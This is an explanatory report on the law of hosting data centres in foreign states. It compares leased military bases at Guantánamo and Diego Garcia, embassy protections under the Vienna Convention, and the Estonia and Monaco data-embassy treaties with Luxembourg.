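# Data centres on foreign soil: leases, jurisdiction and who can compel access

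## What does it mean for one state to host another's data centre?

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines that keep them running. Governments store tax and land records in these buildings, and companies use them to train and run AI models. Increasingly, a data centre stands in one country and serves the government or companies of another. The country where it stands is the *host state*. The foreign state that uses the site, or wants its own law to apply there, is the *guest state*. A few pairs of states have created a *data embassy*, which is a data centre, or part of one, where the host state grants embassy-like protection or allows foreign law to apply. In most foreign hosting, however, a ministry or company rents space or cloud services abroad under the host state's ordinary law.

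The legal questions become serious when the site holds *sensitive compute*, meaning computing equipment whose data, AI models or uninterrupted operation a state or company has strong reason to protect. Equipment that stores a government register is one example. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) explains that Estonia has no paper records for its laws or its land registry. Losing the database could therefore leave a homeowner with no proof of title. Estonia now keeps copies of its land, population and business registers in Betzdorf, Luxembourg, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*.

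The weights of an AI model may also need to be kept secret. These are the learned numbers that make the model work, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid to train it. But a large cluster of AI chips may contain no secrets. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as tightly synchronised computation across densely packed chips, with extreme demand for power and cooling over long periods. Anyone who cuts the electricity can disrupt training without opening a file. A host state's promise not to search the premises therefore matters a lot to the owner of a register or a set of weights, but less to the owner of a cluster, who mostly needs the power to stay on.

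### Five parties, possibly five states

A single data centre can involve several countries, although people speak of "an American data centre" or "a Gulf data centre" as though the building had one nationality. In a hypothetical case, the host state supplies the territory, the police and the electricity grid, while a property fund from a neighbouring country owns the land. An American company is the *operator*, meaning it runs the machines day to day. The customer is a ministry of a third government, and the chips come from a supplier whose own government decides where they may go.

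Each party can hurt the customer in a different way. The landowner can end the lease. The operator can log in, copy data or shut machines down, unless the customer has kept technical means of preventing it. The supplier can withhold spare parts, and its government can attach conditions to an *export licence*, the permission to send controlled goods abroad. The operator's *home state* can give it orders. This is the state whose law governs the operator, usually because the company is incorporated there.

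*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides control of AI computing into three levels: the territory where the data centres are located, the nationality of the companies that own them, and the nationality of the firms whose chips they use. The study examined nine cloud providers with roughly 70 per cent of the world market and found that a country can look well supplied at one level and dependent on other countries at another.

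Data centres are often operated by companies from outside the host country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment value. Among projects reported to have AI uses, the American share was 56 per cent by value. Confirmed domestic operators accounted for 11 per cent of the total value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value and had to use investment as a proxy for computing capacity. Every AI project whose processors they could identify used American-designed chips.

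### Owning the land and ruling it

Ownership of land is a set of rights that the host state's law creates and its courts protect. An owner can keep trespassers out, sell the plot, or build on it if the planning authority agrees. Sovereignty is the supreme authority to decide what the law on that plot is and to send police there. A foreign government that buys a field from a farmer acquires only the farmer's rights, which never included the power to change the criminal law. The same is true if it leases the field. The guest state has to get any further powers from the host state.

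A state's jurisdiction over its territory extends to the computers there. A United Nations group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that "States have jurisdiction over the ICT infrastructure located within their territory" (ICT is information and communications technology). The statement, reproduced in *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes no exception for foreign-owned equipment. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also holds that a state's authority covers cyber infrastructure on its territory as it covers other matters there. A ministry that only spreads its back-ups over several foreign cloud sites therefore gains no legal shelter. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner interviewed in *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026), points out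 that such copies stay fully exposed to the host's courts and warrants.

If a hostile state hacks the server that holds the guest state's records, views differ on whose sovereignty it has violated. Opinio Juris' *New Vulnerabilities* (2021) sets out the legal scholar François Delerue's position that only the state where the computers stand has suffered a violation of its territorial sovereignty. The rival view treats the hack as two operations, one against the machine and one against the data, which would give the guest state a complaint of its own. If Delerue is right, a government that moves its registers abroad also gives the host state part of its standing to protest.

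### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of state authority. *Jurisdiction to prescribe* is the power to make rules for people, things or conduct, sometimes beyond the state's borders. *Jurisdiction to enforce* is the power to act on those rules by search, seizure or arrest, and it normally stops at the border.

The classic ruling on a state's power abroad is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which France disputed Turkey's right to try a French officer after a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. But the court started from the assumption that states were free to extend their laws to events abroad. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) explains that a state now needs some recognised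 link to whatever it wants to regulate abroad.

Several states may have a claim to jurisdiction over the same server room. The host state has one because the machines are on its soil. The operator's home state has one because a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. A third state may rely on a threat to its vital interests. China's data security law, for example, extends to data processing abroad that harms Chinese national security. Van Benthem and colleagues find no rule of customary law that ranks these claims.

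A court in the operator's home state can order the company to produce a customer's files stored in the host state, and can fine the company at home if it refuses. An employee at headquarters may be able to retrieve the files remotely. But the court cannot send police into the data centre unless the host state consents, either case by case or in a treaty. Investigators may not break in over the network either. Unauthorised access to systems abroad can violate the host state's sovereignty even when the purpose is to trace a cybercrime, according to a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

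A production order is hard to classify. It looks domestic because it is addressed to a company within the court's reach, but its purpose is to obtain data from another state's territory. Van Benthem and colleagues think that an order addressed to one particular company may well count as enforcement, which would bring it closer to the *Lotus* prohibition. They also think it is too early to say that state practice has produced a new rule, though governments continue to issue the orders.

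A state can have a legal claim over a data centre without being able to control it. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could assert jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. This includes the 54 per cent on its own soil and, through American operators, 48 per cent of the remainder. Whether Washington could obtain data or stop a machine in that second group depends, they note, on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and its agreements with the host states. The 76 per cent is a first approximation. It may be too low, because so many projects had no identifiable operator, or too high, because little is public about Chinese data centres.

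### Inviolability, immunity and choice of law

Guest states and their suppliers look for protection under three headings that people regularly mix up.

*Inviolability* means the host state must not enter or search a place, or its archives, without consent. Embassies have it under long-standing treaties, but those treaties cover traditional diplomatic missions, and three Baker Botts lawyers, writing for Bloomberg Law, warn governments against relying on them for a data centre. The lawyers recommend a separate binding treaty that exempts the premises from "search, requisition, attachment or execution" (the last two are ways courts seize property for a debt) and treats the stored data as the guest state's archives. They say it should also require the host state to guard the site against intruders.

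*State immunity* protects a foreign state and its property from another state's courts. The immunity belongs to the state, wherever its property is, so it helps least when a private company owns the servers and the guest state is only a customer. Many countries also make an exception for commercial dealings, and renting server space looks much like a commercial deal. The Baker Botts lawyers want the treaty to give the equipment and software licences their own immunity from legal process, because nobody can store or use the data without them.

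A *choice-of-law clause* is much weaker than either. It is a contract term in which the parties choose the law that will govern disputes about the contract. According to a course text from Tampere University, jurisdiction concerns how far a state's authority extends, while conflict of law concerns which state's law settles a particular issue in a dispute. Choice-of-law clauses belong to conflict of law, and they do not bind the host state's police, who are not parties to the contract.

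If a prosecutor in the host state suspects that somebody has used the site for fraud and obtains a search warrant, what the police can do depends on the guest state's legal protection. If the premises are inviolable, the police must stay outside until the guest state agrees to let them in. If the guest state has only state immunity, it can object to being sued or to a court seizing its property, but the police can still investigate the operator's staff and the operator's own machines. If the guest state has only a contract, the search goes ahead, and the guest state and the operator can argue afterwards about who bears the loss, under whichever law governs the contract, such as English law.

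### Why states agree to it

The oldest reason for a guest state to keep data abroad is backup. Estonia turned to foreign hosting after the cyberattacks of 2007, and later wars have strengthened the case for it. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), Russia aimed ballistic missiles at Ukrainian government data centres early in its invasion. An existing embassy building is a poor place for the backup because it may lack the floor space, power supply and cooling. Google Cloud makes this point about Estonia, which chose to rent data-centre space in Luxembourg instead.

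The newer motive is a scarcity of land, water, electricity and chips. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a single AI training site may need at least 200 acres, the largest may draw some 19 million litres of water a day, and the electricity use of the world's data centres could rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 1,200 by 2035. Researchers cited in IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty* found AI processors in 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres), in only 33 countries. A government outside that group can wait, build at great expense, or rent abroad.

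These motives create different degrees of dependence. If the host state breaks the agreement, a state that keeps a backup there loses only a copy of data it still holds at home, while a state that runs its only large AI cluster there loses that cluster. The Tony Blair Institute regards backup as relatively well established and more ambitious uses, from running live government systems abroad to renting AI capacity, as less tested.

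Host states mostly want investment. A small country's own demand may never be enough to attract a large cloud company, but it might be if friendly governments add theirs. Companies also have a reason to favour the arrangement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* describes companies with data centres in cheaper locations that hope to win foreign customers by promising that the customers' own law will govern the data.

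Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, criticises such hosts as "sovereignty-sellers" that offer legal independence on top of American chips and cloud software. The objection is strong if the guest state is worried about depending on American firms, but much weaker if it is worried about missiles. Nighat also points out that drones struck Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026, so a foreign location does not guarantee safety.

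The arrangements that exist or are under way vary a good deal in form:

- Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data-embassy treaty in 2017, a one-of-a-kind regime that gives an Estonian data centre diplomatic status, as the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa describes it in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026).
- Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.
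- Bahrain passed a decree in 2018 under which the law of a foreign customer's own state governs the content that the customer stores there, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *How data embassies can promote data security for all*.
- Saudi Arabia proposed a broader scheme in its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, with three kinds of hub for foreign data and services.
- The Philippines is the planned site of an AI hub with United States backing.
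- The United Arab Emirates is the host state of a joint UAE-US AI campus, for which the American chips need US export licences.

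## What does a long lease give the tenant state, and what does the landlord keep?

Leased military bases are the best-documented cases of one state running a site on another's land. The host state is the landlord and stays sovereign, while the guest state, as tenant, does most of the governing. The published agreements for Guantánamo Bay in Cuba and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean divide the powers quite differently.

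### Guantánamo Bay

The United States governed Cuba for some years after the Spanish-American War of 1898. It would give up power only if Cuba agreed to lease it land for naval stations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015), the research arm of the US Congress. A divided Cuban convention accepted the requirement under pressure, according to History News Network.

Two leases followed in 1903. Under Article III of the first, the *Agreement between the United States and Cuba* (U.S. Department of State, 1903), the United States recognises Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the area, and Cuba consents to American "complete jurisdiction and control" for as long as the occupation lasts. The lease runs "for the time required" for coaling and naval stations, so it has no end date. The United States may also take private land inside the area if it compensates the owners, a power no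 ordinary tenant has. In the second, the *Lease to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (1903), the two governments set the rent at $2,000 a year in gold, exempted the base's supplies from Cuban customs duty and agreed to hand over each other's fugitives.

The *Treaty between the United States of America and Cuba defining their relations* (1934) sets the rule for ending the Guantánamo leases. Under Article III, both leases continue until the two governments agree to change or end them, and the station keeps its boundaries unless the United States abandons it. The United States can therefore leave when it likes, but Cuba cannot end the leases on its own. The rent later rose to $4,085 a year.

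*Does Cuba Have a Right To Terminate the U.S. Lease of Guantanamo Bay?*, a lawyer's post on the blog dwkcommentaries, reviews the arguments Cuba could make. One is that the lease has lost its purpose. The United States took the land in 1903 to protect Cuban independence, and the 1934 treaty rested on friendly relations, which ended with the Cuban Revolution. Another is that the United States obtained the lease by threatening force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties obtained this way, but it applies only to those a state concludes after joining, and Cuba joined decades after 1934. Whatever the merits of these arguments, the United States holds the land, and none of the three texts names a tribunal that could order it to leave.

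### American courts at the base

If Cuban law does not apply at Guantánamo, the question is which law does, if any. That question reached the US Supreme Court because the US government was holding foreign prisoners there and argued that American courts could not review their detention.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), two Australians and twelve Kuwaitis held at Guantánamo relied on the federal habeas corpus statute, which lets courts test whether a detention is lawful. The majority held that the statute reached the base. It cited the lease's words "complete jurisdiction and control" and noted that the United States could keep that control permanently. It also reasoned that the writ acts on the jailer, so a court needs power over the officials, not over the place of detention. A production order addressed to a company at its headquarters works in a similar way. Justice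 Kennedy agreed with the result but put more weight on the site, writing that "this lease is no ordinary lease" because its term is indefinite and at American discretion. The three dissenters, led by Justice Scalia, argued that the statute covers only places within some federal district court's territory, and that Guantánamo lies within none.

*Rasul* interpreted a statute, and Congress later withdrew the courts' power to hear such cases, so the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) under the Constitution. The court accepted that Cuba keeps *de jure* sovereignty, or legal title, over Guantánamo Bay, but found that the United States has *de facto* sovereignty through its complete control. It observed that only American law applies at the base and that the prisoners could not turn to Cuba's courts. The court reasoned that, under the government's theory, Washington could give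 up formal title to a territory, lease back total control and then govern there free of the Constitution. It held that the constitutional guarantee of habeas corpus has full effect at the base.

The court distinguished an earlier case about German prisoners held at Landsberg Prison in occupied Germany. American control there was neither absolute nor indefinite, because the United States answered to its allies and did not plan to stay.

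*Boumediene* concerns detention, and the court also weighed the prisoners' status and the practical obstacles to a hearing, so the ruling does not extend all of American law to every leased site. But if a guest state obtains complete control of a data centre, litigants will probably argue that its own constitution applies there. A state with less than complete control has a weaker legal position than it may appear to have. The legal scholar Colangelo (2009) distinguishes "practical sovereignty", which is control on the ground, from "de facto sovereignty", where the controlling state's laws and legal system also govern. A guest state whose guards control the doors and whose engineers hold the passwords has only practical sovereignty, unless the host state agrees to more.

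### Diego Garcia

Britain administers the Chagos Archipelago, which Mauritius claims, and one of its islands, Diego Garcia, has a joint British and American base. Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2025). Article 1 makes Mauritius sovereign over the whole archipelago. In Article 2 Mauritius, "as sovereign", authorises Britain to exercise Mauritian rights and authorities on Diego Garcia, as far as the "long-term, secure and effective operation of the Base" requires. Britain would thus hold powers delegated for running the base, whereas the United States has complete jurisdiction over the base area at Guantánamo.

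Mauritius would keep title to the land and every power it has not delegated, including those over coins, stamps, fisheries, the environment and the regulation of commercial activity unrelated to the base. It could use most of these powers only after a decision of a Joint Commission, in which each side has a veto. For example, it would need British agreement to regulate a commercial telecommunications service on the island, though not to issue commemorative stamps for it.

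The price is far above Cuba's rent. Britain would pay £165 million a year for three years and £120 million a year for the next ten, a total of £1.695 billion over 13 years. Annual payments would then rise with inflation. Britain would also put £40 million into a trust fund for the Chagossians, the displaced islanders and their descendants, and give Mauritius £45 million a year in development grants for 25 years.

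As of early December 2026 the agreement is signed but not in force, so none of this applies yet. The 99 years run from entry into force and have not begun. Britain must first pass legislation, and the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) reports that it failed to pass. The United States had withdrawn its support amid quarrels with London over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let it use the island for attacks on Iran. On 23 September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that the agreement could not go ahead without American backing. When an MP asked whether ministers would reintroduce the bill, they said only that they would keep working with the other two governments on "a way forward" (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026).

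In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement" but did not make clear how, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to 'recast' UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). He and his Mauritian counterpart agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year, The Rio Times reported in *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Opponents of the deal have a bill in the House of Lords that would attach conditions to any transfer of sovereignty. The government rejected the bill in October, Llewelyn (2026) reported in *Draft law to 'end fog of uncertainty' over Chagos Islands rejected*. Its committee stage, due on 1 December, has been postponed to 2027, according to allAfrica's *L'offensive parlementaire contre l'accord avec le pays reportée à 2027* (2026).

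The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its objection has held it up even though both parties signed. A data centre that depends on a third state's chips could be held up in the same way.

### The clauses that matter

A commercial AI cluster at Guantánamo would breach the lease. The United States promised in July 1903 that nobody would run "a commercial, industrial or other enterprise" there, and OnCuba News interprets this as ruling out any private business platform. At Diego Garcia, the 2025 agreement would let Britain install electronic systems and cables without asking permission, which would cover a military server room. But Britain could develop the land only "for defence purposes", so a company selling computing to outside customers would need new consent.

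A lease's limits on use protect the landlord only to the extent that it can enforce them. The first 1903 lease allows coaling or naval stations "and for no other purpose", yet the United States has since housed migrants, refugees and detainees at Guantánamo Bay. In *Boumediene* the court noted that the United States must obey the lease but is "for all practical purposes, answerable to no other sovereign" for what it does there.

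Britain would police Diego Garcia, control who and what comes in, and manage the radio spectrum. Several of these powers would be "unrestricted", which the text defines as needing neither permission nor notification. Mauritius would have no general right to inspect the base, but its law-enforcement officers could be present on the island to exercise the criminal jurisdiction that Mauritius keeps.

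Mauritius has criminal jurisdiction on Diego Garcia over Mauritian nationals, unless they belong to the British forces or work for the US government, and over anyone on the island without authorisation. Where Britain also has jurisdiction over the same case, Mauritius has the first right to prosecute. Suppose Diego Garcia held a server room, and a Mauritian technician employed by a contractor there was suspected of copying files. Mauritius could prosecute, and Britain would have to help with the investigation, including by seizing evidence and, "in proper cases", handing it over. Britain could insist on getting the evidence back by a set date. It could also ask Mauritius to waive the case, but Mauritius would only have to give the request "sympathetic consideration". A guest state would want a special rule for storage drives seized as evidence, but the agreement has none.

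The rules on civil claims favour the tenant even more. Mauritian courts could hear some claims by or against Mauritians, but not claims over acts done as part of official duties for the base. A British certificate would be conclusive proof that the duties were official.

The arrangement also covers the area around the island. Between 12 and 24 nautical miles out, the two states would decide jointly on any installation or sensor. Farther away, and on the other islands, Mauritius would have to review proposed developments for risks to the base. If Britain still objected after the review, the matter would go to the Joint Commission, with its double veto. Few data-centre tenants could get this much say over their surroundings, though they also have reason to worry about the substation and cable route outside the fence.

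Britain could authorise the United States to run the base jointly, and could admit other states' ships and aircraft if it notified Mauritius. The agreement has no clause allowing Britain to transfer the whole arrangement to another state. Terms on third parties and assignment need more careful drafting for a data centre than for a base, because the operator, the lenders and most of the customers may all be third parties.

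Britain and Mauritius could extend the agreement for 40 years after its initial 99, but only if they agreed on conditions, normally at least two years before it ended. If they failed to agree, Britain would have a right of first refusal for 40 years. Mauritius would have to offer Britain the same terms as anyone else, and Britain would have six months to accept.

Mauritius could end the agreement early only for non-payment, an armed attack connected with Britain or the base, or a direct British threat to attack Mauritius. Britain could contest the ground for termination before five arbitrators, but the agreement would end if it did not start arbitration in time. All other disputes would go to negotiation, with no recourse to a court.

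Neither the Cuban texts nor the 2025 agreement has an article on the condition of the land when it is returned. An airfield can stand empty while diplomats argue about the clean-up, but a tenant state with servers on the site would want time to remove or destroy the drives before the landlord's officers regained the right to enter.

### Where a data centre differs from a base

The tenant state's own soldiers usually guard a military base on leased land. If the landlord changes its mind, it has to remove an armed force or accept its presence, which largely explains why Cuba's objections to the US base at Guantánamo Bay have had so little effect. Data centres usually have private guards, who work under the host state's law and would let the police in.

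Leased sites also differ in how they get their supplies. Guantánamo has a harbour, and Britain and the United States would have unrestricted access to Diego Garcia by sea and air, but an inland data centre usually draws its electricity and water from the host state's networks. Batteries and generators can cover a short power cut, and a training run can resume from its last saved state. A long cut stops the work, so control of the fenced area is worth much less to the tenant if the landlord controls the power line.

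The agreement for each base is between two states, while a data centre is more often the work of several companies. Unlike a harbour, a data centre also holds files that can be copied and sent out over the network. Even a lease that kept the host state out completely would leave the operator open to orders from its home state.

### Treaty lease and ground lease

Most data centres on leased land have a commercial *ground lease*. The tenant rents a plot for decades, builds on it at its own expense and usually loses the building to the landowner when the term ends. The tenant can normally keep the landowner out except for agreed inspections. But it has only private rights, so local law still applies, the police can enter with a warrant, and the host state can expropriate the land.

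This remains true if the host government owns the land. A ministry that signs as landlord can promise only what any other landlord could. To stop its prosecutors and courts from using their ordinary powers, the host state has to bind itself as a state, normally by treaty, and change its domestic law where necessary.

| | Guantánamo Bay | Diego Garcia agreement (not in force) | Commercial ground lease |
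|---|---|---|---|
| End date | None | 99 years, then by agreement | Fixed term, often decades |
| Criminal law on the site | American | British for the base; Mauritian for most Mauritians and for intruders | The host state's |
| Landlord state's police | Stay out, but may demand fugitives | May work on Mauritian cases, with British help | Enter under ordinary law |
| Landlord's grounds for ending it early | None without US consent | Non-payment or armed attack | Breach of the lease, as local law allows |
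| Disputes | No tribunal named | Negotiation; arbitration only over termination | Local courts or agreed arbitration |

A ground lease has some advantages over a treaty for the tenant. A company with a ground lease can sue its landlord for damages, often before arbitrators in a neutral country, while Britain and Mauritius would have to negotiate nearly every dispute under their Diego Garcia agreement. The company can also sign a lease within months, whereas a treaty may have to wait much longer for a parliament and an ally, as the Diego Garcia agreement shows.

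### Does a longer lease bring more control?

A long lease does not by itself give the tenant jurisdiction, though people often treat a 99-year lease as a near-transfer of territory. A company with a 99-year ground lease has no jurisdiction, while Britain would have extensive but shared jurisdiction at Diego Garcia for the same number of years. Two states could also agree by treaty that the host state's police will stay out of a building for five years, which would give the guest state more legal protection during that time than any commercial tenant has in a century. The 99-year term proposed for the US-backed hub in the Philippines would likewise settle how long the tenant may stay, but not whose police may enter.

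The length of a lease can mislead, because a termination clause may let the landlord end it early. If the landlord can cancel a 99-year lease on six months' notice, the tenant state can only count on the next six months.

A long lease gives an investor time to recover the cost of the building and the power connection, though the chips inside will need replacing many times during the term. It may also help extend the tenant state's own law to the site, although length alone does not exclude the host state's law. In *Rasul*, Justice Kennedy relied on the indefinite term of the Guantánamo lease, and in *Boumediene* the court called Guantánamo "no transient possession" before holding that the Constitution's guarantee of habeas corpus applied there.

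## Can a server room be protected like an embassy?

A host state can promise by treaty to keep its police out of a server room, even if the foreign state has no long lease or troops there. Luxembourg has made this promise to Estonia and Monaco. The law on embassies does not clearly cover a building that holds government databases, so both agreements borrow rules from it instead of relying on it directly.

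### What the law on embassies protects

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that almost every state has joined, protects embassies. Under Article 22, the host state's officers may enter a diplomatic mission only if its head consents (Centre for International Law, *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, 1961). The premises and the property on them are immune from search, requisition, attachment and execution, and the host state must guard them against intruders. Article 22 makes no exception for emergencies. The legal scholar Eileen Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009) that the host's officers must stay out even then, and even if the mission is abusing its status.

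Article 27 protects the mission's communications. The mission may write in code or cipher, and the host state may not open the diplomatic bag. But the mission needs the host's consent to install a wireless transmitter. According to Denza, this was probably the most controversial issue at the 1961 conference. Only technologically advanced states had transmitters, and the others disliked having such equipment in buildings they could not enter. The delegates eventually dropped wording that might have implied a right to inspect. A host state may be similarly uneasy about foreign servers in a locked room.

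If the two states break off relations, Article 45 requires the host to keep protecting the premises, property and archives, even during armed conflict. The guest state may also entrust them to a third state that the host accepts.

Servers in the embassy's own basement have all of this protection, provided that the mission uses them for its work. It is harder to claim the same protection for a separate data hall. Article 1 defines the premises as buildings or parts of buildings used for the purposes of the mission, "irrespective of ownership", so even a single rented room could qualify if it served those purposes. Article 3 lists a mission's functions, which include representing its state, protecting its nationals, negotiating, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. The list is not exhaustive, so a lawyer could try to argue that government backup belongs on it, but keeping the land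 register available to people in Estonia has little to do with representing Estonia in Luxembourg. Article 12 also requires the host's express consent before a mission opens offices in another town, so the guest state would have to negotiate in any case.

The best argument for protecting a server room like an embassy relies on the mission's archives rather than the building. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", wording that Britain copied into its *Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964*. The host state may not seize or inspect them, or let a court use them as evidence, even when they are outside the mission. According to Denza's *Inviolability of the Archives*, the drafters chose "inviolable" to impose two duties on the host, which must keep its own authorities away from the archives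 and protect them against everyone else. If a database counts as a document, it should be protected whether the disk is in an embassy or a commercial data centre.

Article 24 covers only the archives "of the mission", so it may not protect everything a government stores in a server room abroad. An embassy's cables and visa files plainly qualify, but a population register belongs to a ministry at home, and copying it to a server abroad does not obviously make it the mission's. A government could put the copy in its ambassador's formal custody, but that would be a weak argument to rely on for protecting a country's records.

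### The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg

The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement on 20 June 2017. Its official English text is in the Luxembourg parliament's file on the bill, Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023). Parliament approved the agreement by 58 votes to 2, and Luxembourg's official gazette published the approving law on 6 December 2017 as Mémorial A no. 1029. This step matters because, as the Baker Botts lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law point out, some constitutions do not allow treaties to apply directly. They advise a guest state to make sure the agreement has effect in the host's domestic law before it moves any data.

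The two governments say in the preamble that their agreement is "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention, but that the Convention is "not sufficient to set a legal framework" for hosting data. Luxembourg's government told parliament in a memorandum that the data centre is not an embassy in law or in diplomacy, that the Convention does not apply to the agreement, and that no individual receives any privilege or immunity.

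**The room (Articles 1 and 2).** Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in full working condition and gives Estonia's representative access to it. Estonia pays rent under a separate lease, which ministers signed in October 2017, according to ERR News' *Data embassy bill passes first reading in Riigikogu*.

**Entry (Article 3).** No Luxembourg administrative, judicial, military or police official may enter without the prior approval of Estonia's authorised representative. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety, so the room has less protection than an embassy. The exception is sensible, since a fire among the servers could spread to the rest of the building, but the agreement does not specify who decides that there is an emergency or explicitly require Luxembourg to report afterwards.

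Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the room as well as it protects itself. Its government told parliament that this meant meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

Under Article 5, the machines and software licences that Estonia installs are immune from "every form of legal process". A creditor with an unpaid judgment against Estonia therefore cannot have bailiffs seize the servers.

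**Data and communications (Article 6).** Everything that Estonia stores in the room counts as archives of the Republic of Estonia, which removes the difficulty with Article 24 of the Convention. The land register is therefore inviolable even though no diplomat has ever used it. The weights of an AI model that the Estonian government stored there would probably be inviolable too, because the definition does not depend on what the files contain. But this protection covers only data stored in the room, while a mission's archives are protected wherever they are. Any protection for a backup tape on its way to Tallinn would have to come from other parts of the article, which treat Estonia's official communications like those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia may use any encryption and its own couriers, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the traffic.

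Under Article 7, Estonia may not use the premises in a way that conflicts with the purpose of the agreement or with international law. The purpose is to host Estonian data and systems, so Estonia probably could not rent spare racks to an AI company. Luxembourg has no right to inspect the premises to check that Estonia is complying.

Under Article 8, international law and European Union law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law fills gaps where applicable. Estonian law does not appear in the clause. The parliamentary committee gave tax as an example of a local rule that still applies. If negotiation fails, three arbitrators decide the dispute, and their award is final. Each state appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a president who is a national of neither state. If a seat is still empty after three months, either state may ask the President of the International Court of Justice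 to fill it.

Under Article 10, either Estonia or Luxembourg can terminate the agreement on 24 months' notice, so Estonia can count on only two years at a time. After termination, Luxembourg must hand the archives and equipment to Estonia's authorised representative and nobody else. If no such representative can be identified, Luxembourg must protect them as it protects its own archives, and may give them only to "a legal representative" of Estonia.

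The last provision makes most sense if a foreign power has occupied Estonia. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Estonia's Digital Embassies and the Concept of Sovereignty* (2019) presents the facility as a backup for that case. The agreement has no test for choosing between a government in exile and an administration installed by the occupier, so Luxembourg would have to decide which of them represented Estonia. The handover rule applies only after termination. Until then, access to the server room depends on the representative Estonia has named through diplomatic channels, so Estonia would want that person, or a successor, to be out of an invader's reach.

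### Whose soil is it?

People often describe the room as Estonian territory. *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, a promotional page by the Luxembourg government, claims that such data centres, like embassies, "constitute sovereign territory of the country that owns the data". Georgetown Security Studies Review and Microsoft use similar language.

Embassies are on the host state's territory, and so is the Estonian data centre in Luxembourg. Article 21 of the Vienna Convention concerns premises that the sending state acquires on the host's territory and under the host's laws, and Article 41 obliges diplomats to respect those laws. The Luxembourg parliament's committee likewise placed the data centre on Luxembourg's territory. Luxembourg has agreed not to use certain powers there, which a state can do without giving up land. *Data Extraterritoriality*, in the Texas Law Review, notes that a host can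 even consent to another state enforcing foreign law on the host's territory.

Suppose a technician assaults a colleague in Estonia's server room in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's criminal law applies, because the room is not Estonian soil. The police need Estonia's approval to enter the room, unless the assault is still going on and counts as an emergency. But they can arrest the technician in the corridor, because the agreement gives no immunity to people. A diplomat, by contrast, could not be arrested anywhere in the country and could refuse to testify.

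### What is in the room

The room holds Estonia's land, population and business registers, the cadastre, which records plots and boundaries, and the State Gazette, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. Estonia updates some datasets in real time and others through periodic backups, according to e-Estonia (2020), the government's showcase for its digital services. The site can run the most critical public services if the systems in Estonia fail.

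Luxembourg's parliamentary committee noted in 2017 that the centre would have no link to the internet, which would make an online attack less likely. Real-time copying would still need a connection, presumably a private line.

The building belongs to LuxConnect, a company majority-owned by the Luxembourg state. The state that made the treaty promise therefore also controls the landlord, so Estonia does not have to deal with a private owner with different interests. But the agreement gives no immunity from court orders to the suppliers that e-Estonia lists as partners in developing the government cloud: Cybernetica, Dell EMC, Ericsson, OpenNode and Telia.

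Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg has operated since 2018. In 2021, Estonia announced plans for a second one in another country, but the one in Luxembourg was still the only one running in 2023, according to *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative* (Kolessova, 2023).

### Monaco's version

Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so a single disaster could destroy both a data centre and its backup. It looked for a secure site at least 150 kilometres away and now keeps a duplicate of its government cloud in Bissen, Luxembourg. The text of its agreement with Luxembourg, signed on 15 July 2021, is in Asselborn (2023), *Projet de loi 7957*. Luxembourg's Council of State, which advises on bills, found the agreement similar to the Estonian one but much more detailed on some points.

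| | Embassy under the Vienna Convention | Estonia, 2017 | Monaco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in an emergency | Only with consent | Presumed consent | Presumed consent, and Luxembourg must inform Monaco at once |
| Protected archives | The mission's, wherever they are | The state's, in the room | The state's, in the room |
| Immunity for people | Yes, for diplomats | None | None |
| Remote access by host officials | No specific clause | No specific clause | Only with Monaco's consent |
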